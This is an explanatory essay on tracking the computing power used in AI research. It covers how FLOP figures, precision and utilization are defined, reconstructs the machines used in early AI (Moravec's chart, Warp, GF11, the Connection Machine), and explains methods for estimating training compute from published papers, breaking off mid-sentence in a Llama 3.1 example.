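# Tracking the Computing Power Used in Machine-Learning Research: How to Find the Largest Hardware Applied to AI, and Why It Is Hard

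## What counts as the most powerful hardware used for AI

Most artificial intelligence (AI) today comes from machine learning, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's output fits a large set of examples. This process, called training, takes a great deal of calculation. Researchers call the amount of calculation "compute", and they also use the word loosely for the hardware that does the calculating. The hardware used for AI has grown from the computers of the 1950s to campuses with hundreds of thousands of chips.

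Finding the most powerful machine used for AI at each date is hard because no one has kept a complete register of these machines and because the question is vague. "Powerful" can refer to several quantities, and a machine can be "applied to AI" in several ways.

### Why forecasters want the series

Trends in chips are good evidence about when much more capable AI systems will arrive if AI improves mainly because hardware improves, but weak evidence if it improves mainly because people write better software. The forecasting group AI Impacts described the problem in roughly these terms in *Research topic*, a list of possible studies on hardware, software and AI, and noted that many people base their predictions on hardware while others decline to. The group thought hardware and software could plausibly substitute for each other, so that a crude program on a fast machine might match a clever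 program on a slow one, but it was unclear how far this goes.

The list gives each proposed study a rough estimate of the hours it would take and a value out of ten, though the group warned against taking the values very seriously. Interviewing AI researchers would take 20 hours and scored 7. Re-solving a 1980s problem with modern methods on 1980s hardware would take 2,000 hours and scored 9. Searching for natural experiments, such as early projects with very large hardware budgets, would take 80 hours and scored 7. That search needs a record of the largest machines, because identifying early projects with unusual hardware requires knowing what was typical at the time.

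*Forecasting compute driven AI progress*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives a simpler causal account, in which more spending and cheaper compute lead to larger models trained on more data, and those models are better. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays, describes compute as probably the easiest input to AI progress to quantify, easier than data or algorithms. This is a practical reason to measure compute, but it doesn't show that compute matters most.

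### Operations, speed and precision

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, such as one addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions and very large values. A count of FLOP measures the amount of work, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed. *Transformative AI and Compute* likens the count to the distance of a journey, which takes more or less time depending on the vehicle. Many writers drop the slash and write FLOPs or FLOPS, so readers often have to guess which measure is meant. The petaflop/s-day is a unit of work, not speed, and equals 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

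Even a single operation can be counted in different ways. A neural network (a model built from layers of simple numerical units) mostly multiplies numbers and adds the results to a sum. *Transformative AI and Compute* points out that some people count such a multiply-and-add as one FLOP and others as two. This difference alone can put their counts a factor of two apart. For older computers, the usual measure is MIPS, millions of instructions per second. One FLOP usually takes several instructions, and the number depends on the processor's design, so there is no fixed conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s.

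An AI chip is a processor suited to training neural networks, such as a data-center graphics processor (GPU) or Google's TPU. Its maker advertises a theoretical top speed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's peak performance as the sum of these speeds across all its AI chips.

The figure means little without a numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Pilz and colleagues compare lowering the precision to writing $15,228,349,053.84 as $15 billion, which takes less space. Chips also process shorter numbers much faster. NVIDIA's ratings for its H100 chip differ by a factor of more than 100: 34 trillion operations per second (34 teraFLOP/s) at 64 bits, 67 at 32 bits, 1,979 at 16 bits and 3,958 at 8 bits. The last two figures assume "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some calculations that involve zeros. Without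 it, those values are half as large, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page.

AI developers have moved down this scale, from 32 bits to 16 in the late 2010s and now partly to 8. Much scientific simulation still needs 64 bits. For this reason, R&D World objected to a comparison between Google's Ironwood and the supercomputer El Capitan. Ironwood, an AI system, was rated by its 8-bit peak, while El Capitan had reached about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in a 64-bit test.

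No program keeps every chip busy all the time. Chips wait for data from memory or from each other, and software may be poorly suited to the hardware. Utilization is the share of peak performance that a program achieves in practice. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% when they estimate how much hardware a training run needed, but actual utilization can be much lower. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, measured how fast various models train on the kind of chips that universities own. With default settings, estimates based on the chips' specifications were too optimistic by a factor of six. On four A100 chips, training the small language model Pythia-1B would take 41 days with default settings and 18 with the best settings the team found.

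A single headline figure can mislead about both precision and utilization. In *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word*, Eadline (2023) was puzzled by a report that China had 197 exaFLOP/s (197 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) of computing power, because all the machines on the Top500, the best-known list of supercomputers, totaled 5.24 exaFLOP/s. An industry analyst suggested to him that the Chinese figure might use a lower precision and probably included internet companies' data centers. Eadline added that a Top500 result is the speed an entire machine achieves in completing one 64-bit test, whereas anyone can produce an aggregate by adding up rated speeds.

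### One machine, several figures

Suppose a hypothetical machine has 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits, which is about the same as an H100 without sparsity. A team trains one model on it for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds, at 40% utilization.

| | At 16 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance | 1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Achieved speed | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
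| Total operations in 30 days | 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

A press release would probably give the 8-bit peak, or double it to 4 × 10¹⁸ with sparsity. An engineer who timed a 16-bit run would report a tenth of the sparse figure. The team's paper might describe the same run as 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP or as 12,000 petaflop/s-days, and a reader who calculated the total from the chip count without accounting for utilization would get 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the run continued for another month, the total would double, but the speeds in the table would not change.

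### Installation, training run, fleet and researcher

The hypothetical machine had one owner, one site and one job. In practice, the speed of an installation, the total operations of a training run, the size of a fleet and the computing power available to a typical researcher are separate quantities that can differ greatly.

An installation is a set of machines at one site that can work together on one task. The largest that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips and a peak speed of about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. They count each campus as a separate installation, which is workable but a little arbitrary, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained models across several campuses.

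A training run is one continuous effort to train one model, and its size is a poor guide to the largest installation at the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned systems in the same study had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs required. Runs also grew longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which raised their total computation without any new hardware. The published total usually covers only the final run, but developers make many trial runs first, and *Transformative AI and Compute* cautions that a model's full cost can differ significantly from the cost of its last run.

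A fleet is all the AI chips that one organization owns or rents, across all sites and uses. To add up different chips, Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, converts them into H100-equivalents in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, divided by an H100's. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. The unit works tolerably for systems built since about 2021 and worse for older ones. Epoch AI advises readers to treat it as a "sense" of size.

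The number of chips a company owns can differ from the number it uses for its own AI work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. But Google rents much of this capacity to other firms or uses it for other internal work, so its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use all of it. OpenAI, by contrast, rents most of the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so a list of owners greatly understates the computing power OpenAI uses.

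OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity in terms of electrical power. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the company used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Electrical power roughly tripled each year. Computing power grew faster, around fourfold according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026), because newer chips do more work per watt.

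The typical researcher has far less computing power. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024 and found that most could use one to eight GPUs, typically four, for days at a time. One professor's college had no cluster, only four consumer graphics cards in a desktop computer. The sample is small, and the team recruited it through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still cites what appears to be the same survey. Shared machines are larger. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, puts a usual campus resource at a few hundred GPUs and company clusters at hundreds to tens of thousands.

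Averages hide this spread. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) asked researchers in natural language processing how many GPUs they could use, and 229 answered. Some 62% had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each, up to 3,000, and together they had 85.6% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs reported. The mean was 49, but hardly anyone had close to that number. A record of the largest hardware used over time therefore differs from a record of typical hardware, and people still dispute which of the two a given figure from the early decades of AI belongs to.

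### What "applied to AI" can mean

Even if everyone agrees to compare installations by 16-bit peak performance, they can disagree about which installations to include. They could count machines bought for AI, machines that can run AI whether or not they do, machines that have run AI at least once, or machines that spend most of their time on AI.

A scientific supercomputer ten times as fast as the hypothetical machine above might simulate the climate all year except for one day, when a visiting team trains a neural network on it. It wouldn't count if hardware had to be bought for AI or used mainly for AI. If hardware only has to be able to run AI, or to have run it, the supercomputer ranks well above the smaller machine. In its one day of AI use, at 40% utilization, it would perform about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what the smaller machine performed in its month.

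Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, raises the same problem. The Department of Energy had it designed for many branches of science, but with 27,648 chips suitable for AI, it was also the leading AI supercomputer of 2019 in the data of Pilz and colleagues. They acknowledge that the big early systems served mainly scientific research and may not be directly comparable with later ones. Their dataset continues under a more cautious name, GPU Clusters. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) describes clusters with chips that "may be used" for AI, which are selected by theoretical performance. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* page, many of these clusters do other work, and some lack the network that demanding AI jobs need.

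Whether a machine could run AI is the easiest test to apply, because announcements often give chip types and counts, while a breakdown of the machine's time by task requires the operator's own records. But forecasters should not rely on this test alone. A machine that could have run AI and never did shows what was possible at the time, but it cannot explain any of AI's progress. The climate machine's single day of AI use can explain some of that progress, and the number of operations it performed for the neural network is a better measure of its contribution than its peak speed. A historical record should therefore list each machine's speed and actual AI use separately, even if the figure for AI use is often missing.

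The choice of which systems to count affects the measured growth rate as well as the names on the list. Pilz and colleagues put Colossus in March 2025 at over 50 times the performance of Summit, the leader in January 2019, or growth of roughly 1.9 times a year. (One of their footnotes gives Summit 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which would make the gap less than sixfold. Summit's chip count implies 3.5 × 10¹⁸, so the exponent is probably a slip.) Their trend line through systems that ranked in the top ten when they opened gives 2.5 times a year, and the line for company-owned systems alone gives 2.7. A series that starts with a large scientific machine shows slower growth because it starts from a high base.

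## Reconstructing the machines of early AI research

Some of the evidence about which computers researchers used in the first decades of AI comes from people's memories. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a chart from what he knew of the field to explain why AI had advanced so slowly. He wrote that general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. After 1990, the power available to AI programs doubled every year.

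### What Moravec counted

*The big freeze* (1998), a chart in Moravec's book *Robot*, shows the speed of AI computers by year. Moravec was interested in the power available to an individual program, which for most of the period meant the machine that a typical laboratory or researcher had. The table lists the machines he named. The 1970s price comes from *Power and Presence* (1998), an earlier web version of the same material.

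| Period | Typical machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | Comparable to a 1990s supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

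Speed hardly changed because the money available for each machine fell about as fast as computers improved. Military support for AI declined after the Vietnam War, and in the 1980s a growing number of research groups shared a modest budget for computers. By 1990 the machines were so cheap that researchers had no reason to buy cheaper ones, and as hardware improved, their computers began to get faster. Moravec estimated that the typical AI computer ran at 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

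These are round numbers. Exact yearly doubling from 1 MIPS in 1990 gives 16 MIPS in 1994 and 256 in 1998, about half of what he stated, and *Power and Presence* puts personal computers at 30 MIPS in 1995. These differences hardly matter on a chart where each step is a factor of ten or more. A disagreement about the 1960s is more serious. The paper says AI laboratories had already dropped from supercomputers to medium-sized machines by then, while *Power and Presence* says defense money still gave them access to $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s.

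Moravec had firmer data for a companion chart, *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (1998), which covers the price and speed of 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. He credited a computer architecture class at New York University with the figures for 1987 to 1994. But those data only show how much computing power $1,000 could buy each year, and the AI chart also depends on which computers AI researchers had.

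Moravec treated computer chess as an exception and plotted it separately, with a row of knights. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and some researchers designed special chess hardware. The caption to a later version of the chart, *AI's Sudden Boil*, rates such hardware at the speed of the slowest general-purpose computer that could emulate it. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec credited Deep Blue with about 3 million MIPS. Its general-purpose processors could do only 1,000 MIPS, so the rule multiplies its plotted speed by about 3,000.

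He suspected further exceptions in oil exploration and intelligence gathering, where the work was secret. His own paper contains another, Sphinx II, a speech recognizer that a Carnegie Mellon group demonstrated in 1992 on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of specialized signal-processing circuits. The chart's yearly doubling would give 4 MIPS for that year.

### Hanson's question about the maximum

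In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked which researchers' computers Moravec's argument was about. If progress depends on the median researcher's machine, he wrote, a funder could greatly speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it depends on the most powerful machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed evidence of how powerful that machine was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought AI researchers had used Connection Machines before 1990. These computers, made by the company Thinking Machines, had thousands of very simple processors working in parallel.

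Moravec gave two reasons why AI researchers had so little computing power. John McCarthy and other founders of the field thought they didn't need more, and passed this attitude on to generations of students. More importantly, AI researchers never had the money to buy or maintain a supercomputer. Robotics groups had tried to build cheap special-purpose machines for vision, but getting the hardware and compilers working took about five years, and by then general-purpose computers offered the same power for less.

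Moravec described the Connection Machine as an especially big effort of this kind. Several CM-2s, each with 4,096 processors, had gone to a handful of AI sites such as the research institute SRI. Moravec tried to use one during a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992. His program combined a robot's sensor readings into a map of its surroundings. He tried half a dozen ways of fitting it onto the CM-2, but the program had to keep realigning two grids, and the processors spent so much time exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from the Sparc-2 workstation on his desk. He concluded that he would have done better with two workstations. Other users had the same experience, and the CM-2s in AI laboratories got very little use.

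The later CM-5 had a more flexible network, but even the smallest model cost a few million dollars, too much for any AI project he knew of. Most of the few supercomputers were at the national laboratories that designed nuclear weapons or at the National Security Agency (NSA), which used them to crack codes. Even the Control Data and Cray machines that played chess did so only during testing, before delivery to the weapons laboratories.

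This firsthand testimony usefully distinguishes having a machine from getting work out of it, but it is weak evidence about the maximum because Moravec measured only one program, on one machine, two years after the period in question. Some of his other remarks point to a higher maximum than his chart shows. He mentioned running learning programs on a few dozen computers at once, for weeks over holiday periods. If each was as fast as his Sparc-2, together they would have provided several hundred MIPS. He also told another commentator, David Villa, that "AI type efforts" of the 1960s in automatic translation and the management of nuclear war had received funding on the scale of a national priority. Counting those projects as AI would raise the maximum for that decade.

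The two men also argued about whether concentrating hardware would have helped. Moravec estimated that giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1% would multiply each researcher's computing power by 100, equal to about seven years of hardware progress, though the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. He then modeled a thousand researchers who start with 100 MIPS each, assuming that human-level AI requires 10⁸ MIPS and that the cost of computing halves every year. The standard machine is fast enough in year 20. If only ten researchers share the same hardware budget, they have enough power in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, a formula for the rate of successful trials given the number of researchers and the speed of their machines. Nobody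 had one, and without it there is no way to choose between the median and the maximum computing power, so a historical record needs both.

### Whether MIPS can compare these machines

Anders Sandberg, another contributor to the commentary, objected to using MIPS because the figure depends heavily on the test program and on the processor's design. Some processors do in one complex instruction what others do in several simple ones. Sandberg thought MIPS probably worked well for comparing similar programs on similar machines but might give no useful information about very different ones. He still accepted it, both for lack of a better unit and because an error in the unit matters less when the estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten.

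Moravec answered that he used MIPS only as a convenient common notation. He took his figures for recent machines from suites of test programs and converted the scores to MIPS at fixed rates: 1 MIPS per point on Spec-92, 40 on Spec-95 and 0.66 on MacBench. The suites tested calculation, memory and other parts of the machine, and their results usually agreed within a factor of two.

That works well for the workstations and personal computers of the 1990s, but not for a CM-2, which may run one program well and another hardly at all. Moravec's figure of 40 MIPS reflects how well his mapping program suited the machine, and a different program could have produced a very different number.

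### Neural networks on the fastest machines available

Researchers who trained neural networks in the late 1980s left better evidence about the maximum computing power used, because training was so slow that some of them sought out unusually fast computers and published their timings. They mostly used backpropagation, which runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and works backward to adjust the strength, or weight, of each connection.

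Some of the strongest evidence against a 1-MIPS maximum comes from Moravec's own university, Carnegie Mellon. *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed* (Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues, 1988) used Warp, a ten-processor machine that Carnegie Mellon had developed and General Electric sold for about $350,000. Warp had a peak speed of 100 million FLOP/s. Each processor could also do whole-number arithmetic at up to 10 MIPS, giving the machine a peak of 100 MIPS. Moravec's chart, which also measures speed in MIPS, shows 1 for that date.

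The team used Warp routinely for research. Navlab, a modified Chevrolet van that drove itself, carried a Warp, and the team trained a network with 105,084 connections to find the road. Training took 40 passes through about 50,000 simulated road images and around 3.5 hours of Warp time. The whole run used roughly 9 × 10¹¹ FLOP, assuming each connection needs a little over four operations per image.

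A year later IBM let two Carnegie Mellon researchers write neural-network software for GF11, an experimental parallel computer with 566 processors. One of them had been using a smaller machine, a Convex C-1, for speech recognition, and a typical training run took about a week. *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* (Witbrock and Zagha, 1989) reports a measured speed of 901 million connections per second on GF11. It lists the VAX 780, a member of the family that Moravec rated at 1 MIPS, at 0.027 million. The ratio of about 33,000 probably exaggerates the difference in general speed, since GF11's designers built it for floating-point work, but adjusting for that would still leave GF11 far above 1 MIPS.

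### Connections per second

Witbrock and Zagha calculated their figure by multiplying the number of connections in the network by the number of training examples processed and dividing by the time. To convert it to FLOP/s, they counted the arithmetic. In the forward pass, each connection needs one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass it needs two of each, except for connections from the input units, which need one of each because no error has to travel further back. With W connections in total, of which W_i come from the input units, the number of operations per connection is

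4 + 2 × (W − W_i) / W

so it lies between 4 and 6, depending on the network's shape. The standard test was NETtalk, a network with 13,826 connections that learns to convert English text into phonetic symbols. Nearly all its connections start at the input, and the factor is 4.23. GF11's 901 million connections per second therefore equal 3.8 billion FLOP/s. The formula leaves out the arithmetic for changing the weights and for calculating each unit's output.

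Other researchers counted differently, and Witbrock and Zagha warned that the unit had no standard definition. *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, by Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues at Thinking Machines, reports 180 million "interconnections" per second for a CM-2 with 65,536 processors. That figure covers only the forward pass, and the paper's figure for complete training is 40 million. Its comparison table nevertheless sets the 180 million beside a training figure of 17 million for Warp. This makes the CM-2 appear more than ten times as fast as Warp, when the ratio for training is 2.4.

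The same problem affects older machines in the published tables. Zhang and colleagues list the VAX 8600 at 2 million per second, while Witbrock and Zagha list what appears to be the same computer, as the DEC 8600, at 0.06 million. Leaving out the backward pass can't explain a 33-fold difference, so the programs must have differed greatly in quality or in what they counted.

A machine's speed also depends on how often the program changes the weights. GF11 was fast because it adjusted them only once per pass through NETtalk's 12,022 examples, and each adjustment required all the processors to share their results. Witbrock and Zagha timed it at 1,231 million connections per second with 512 processors running, though hardware faults made the results of that run wrong. They estimated that adjusting the weights after every 512 examples would have cut the speed to about 180 million.

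The speeds in the table below are rough. They are based only on training figures, converted at 4.23 operations per connection, or 5 for the CM-2, where Zhang and colleagues used a network of a different shape.

| Machine | Million connections per second | Approximate speed, million FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| VAX 780 | 0.027 | 0.1 |
| Convex C-1 | 1.8 | 8 |
| CM-2 with 4,096 processors | 2.5 | 13 |
| Cray-2 supercomputer | 7 | 30 |
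| Warp | 17 | 70 |
| CM-2 with 65,536 processors (extrapolated) | 40 | 200 |
| GF11 with 356 processors | 901 | 3,800 |

Warp was faster than the Cray-2, a far more expensive machine. Commercial computers designed specifically for neural networks weren't especially fast. In Zhang and colleagues' list, the ANZA Plus and TRW's Mark V reach 10 million interconnections per second and SAIC's Sigma-1 reaches 5 to 8 million, while a Cray X-MP reaches 50 million. The units are inconsistent, so the ranking is only suggestive, but it fits Moravec's complaint that special-purpose hardware was seldom worth the effort.

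### What a CM-2 could do for AI

Zhang and colleagues ran their test on a CM-2 with 4,096 processors, the size that Moravec had used. They trained 64 copies of a network that cleaned up noisy images of letters, and got 2.5 million weight updates per second. They extrapolated the figure for the full-size machine from this test, assuming there would be enough training examples to keep all its processors busy. The smaller machine's result, which came from the manufacturer's own staff, is modest at about 13 million FLOP/s. Allowing for several instructions per FLOP, it is in the same broad range as Moravec's 40 MIPS.

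Better software ran much faster on the same design. *Efficiently modeling neural networks on massively parallel computers* (1992) describes neural-network code from Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories. Thinking Machines had timed the code at 1.3 billion interconnects per second, or about 3 billion FLOP/s, on a full-size CM-2. That is a little over two operations per interconnect, which suggests that the figures cover only the forward pass. This reading also fits Witbrock and Zagha's estimate that an unpublished CM-2 program by Alexander Singer, probably the same code, would train at 400 to 650 million connections per second. At the same speed per processor, a 4,096-processor machine, a sixteenth of the full size, would still reach almost 190 million FLOP/s.

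The difference came largely from communication between processors. The Los Alamos code had almost no communication overhead except when it summed results across the processors. The program by Zhang and colleagues spent about a third of its time passing data, always between neighboring processors. Niebur and Brettle used a CM-2 to simulate 16,384 biologically realistic neurons with about 1,000 connections each, and found that communication between neurons was the most demanding part of the work. Communication was also a problem for Moravec's map-making program. He was right that the machine suited a narrow range of tasks, but those tasks included backpropagation, which was an important AI method by the 1990s.

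He was right that the supercomputers were in weapons laboratories, but the Los Alamos code shows that at least one of those laboratories was writing fast neural-network software. None of this contradicts his report that the CM-2s in AI laboratories were mostly idle, since a benchmark takes minutes and doesn't show how people used a machine for the rest of the year.

### From clusters to graphics cards

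Moravec's holiday runs on dozens of workstations were a forerunner of clusters, which connect many ordinary computers permanently to make a fast machine more cheaply. In 2000 a team trained neural networks on Bunyip, a cluster of 196 Pentium III processors that cost $150,913. *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* (2019) gives its speed as 163.3 billion FLOP/s on a network with 1.73 million adjustable parameters, about 43 times the speed GF11 had achieved. The longest run took around 57 hours and 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 35,000 times the total for the Navlab network. Because the team published the total as well as the speed, its work is much easier to place in a record than most earlier work. For many older projects, only later estimates of training compute exist.

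Supercomputers ran brain-like networks in the same decade. IBM researchers simulated 55 million neurons on a BlueGene/L with 32,768 processors. Their aim was to study the cortex, so whether the simulation belongs in a record of AI hardware depends on how broadly one defines AI.

Other researchers turned to graphics cards, which were designed for video games but are also good at the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks. By 2011 several groups were training image-recognition networks on them. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, which led much of the field to adopt this approach, on two consumer cards with a combined peak of roughly 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* gives the peak of Titan, the largest supercomputer that year, as 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 9,000 times as much.

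MIT FutureTech uses Titan to estimate what training a current AI model would have cost in 2012, and ENIAC, which ran at about 500 FLOP/s, to estimate the cost in 1946. These estimates are about what money could have bought, so they are not a reason to include Titan in a record of AI hardware for 2012.

### Installed, available and usefully applied

These quantities can differ widely even for one machine, as they did for GF11. IBM had installed 566 processors with a combined peak of 11.4 billion FLOP/s. In August 1989 only 356 of them worked reliably enough for the neural-network program, which left 7.1 billion available. The program achieved 3.8 billion. That figure came from a benchmark run while the disk system was out of order, and it excludes the time to load the training data. Witbrock and Zagha had hoped to tackle speech recognition but reported no results on it. They also conceded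 that because GF11 changed its weights infrequently, it might conceivably take longer to learn NETtalk than one of the slower machines in their table.

The record holder for the late 1980s depends on what counts as use for AI. GF11 holds the record if having run a neural network is enough. If the machine had to be used regularly for AI research, Warp is the better candidate of the two, though it was only about a fiftieth as fast. Online lists of supercomputer sites include larger installations, but there is usually no evidence that anyone used them for AI.

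Moravec's flat line describes the typical machine reasonably well. Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, two neural-network researchers whom MIT FutureTech quotes, wrote in 1990 that most work in their field still ran on serial computers, whose limited speed kept the networks small. But by 1988 at the latest, the most powerful machines were far above the line, Warp by a factor of about 100 and GF11 by much more. The neural-network papers don't show what the maximum was before the mid-1980s, because their timings begin too late. The best evidence for those years comes from the computers that ran chess programs, though the programmers could use the fastest of these only until they were delivered to the weapons laboratories.

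## Estimating compute from published papers

The Bunyip team published the total number of operations in its longest run as well as the machine's speed. Many later papers give neither. They describe a model, its training data and perhaps the hardware, so readers have to estimate the compute themselves. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez introduced two ways to do this in OpenAI's 2018 web article *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*. One method counts the operations that training requires, and the other multiplies the speed of the chips by the time they ran.

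### Counting operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has N parameters and its developers train it on D tokens, the usual estimate is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 comes from the same count that Witbrock and Zagha made for 1980s networks. Each parameter needs two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, two to work out how much it contributed to the error and two to pass the error back. Connections from the input units need only four operations in total, but they hardly affect the overall count in a model with dozens of layers.

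Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute fills in its database of AI models, gives a more general version. For each training example, the forward pass takes about two operations per connection, and the forward and backward passes together take about six. The total is this figure multiplied by the number of connections, the number of training examples, and the number of times the developers went through them. Epoch AI prefers this method whenever a paper gives enough information, because a calculation from chip time usually depends on a guess about utilization.

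The short formula works for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so N has to be the number of active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates the compute of several open models this way. One of them, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and its developers trained it on 17 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 31 times as much.

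Image networks cause the opposite error because they use the same parameter many times. OpenAI used the example of DQN, a network that learned to play video games from screen images. Its first layer has only 3,072 parameters but applies each of them at 400 positions in the image, so that layer takes 1.23 million multiply-adds per forward pass. An estimate from its parameter count would be 400 times too low.

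Some parameters need no arithmetic. A language model starts by looking up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table, which takes no multiplication. In small models this table can hold a large share of the parameters. Epoch AI uses the original 2017 Transformer, the design behind most current language models, as an example. Epoch AI counts about 62 million embedding parameters out of 213 million, and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the training run by adding up the other layers one by one. The short formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. OpenAI estimated 0.089 petaflop/s-days for the same model, or 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

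The formula also leaves out part of the attention mechanism, in which the model compares each token with others in the same passage. These comparisons involve no parameters, and the compute they need per token grows with the length of the passage. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large dense model that Meta released in 2024, Epoch AI's layer-by-layer formulas give a total about 8% higher than the short formula's when passages are 8,192 tokens long. At 131,072 tokens, the longest that Meta used in training, they give more than double the short formula's compute per token, although software can skip some of the comparisons.

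### Counting chip time

The other method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

OpenAI uses AlexNet as an example. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, according to its paper, and each card has a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. With 5.5 days and an assumed utilization of 33%, the total is about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Counting operations instead, based on 1.2 million images, 90 passes through them and 0.75 billion multiply-and-adds per image, gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

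OpenAI printed both calculations for five systems. The figures below are in petaflop/s-days.

| System | From operations | From chip time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.1 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

The two estimates agree well, but this isn't a fully independent test because the analyst chooses the utilization. OpenAI assumed 33% for four of these systems and 50% for Deep Speech 2. Amodei was the first author of the Deep Speech 2 paper and may well have known its true utilization. At 33%, the chip-time estimate would have been 0.16, about half the estimate from the other method.

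Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30% to 50%, so a guess in that range will be roughly right if the run was typical. Small academic runs may be much less efficient, as Khandelwal and colleagues found with the software's default settings.

Missing details about precision can matter just as much. OpenAI wrote that one version of ImageGPT, a network that generates pictures, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of 2,500 V100 chips running for one day, but didn't give the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16 bits because a large company had trained the model in 2020. Assuming 30% utilization as well, it estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. For MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for a week on one V100, neither the precision nor the use of the chip's special matrix circuits was reported, and these details could change the estimate by a factor of four. If a paper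 doesn't name the chip, Epoch AI may have to infer it from the institution and the year, for example by assuming that Google used its latest TPUs.

The weakest figure in OpenAI's article is for Google's neural machine translation system. The paper reported 96 K80 GPUs running for nine days, or about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. But the production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data and went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied the paper's figure by the geometric mean of that range, about 32, and plotted the system at 79 petaflop/s-days. The chart does not distinguish this point from the others, although most of its value comes from the multiplier.

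### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test of the two methods because Meta published nearly everything they require. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives

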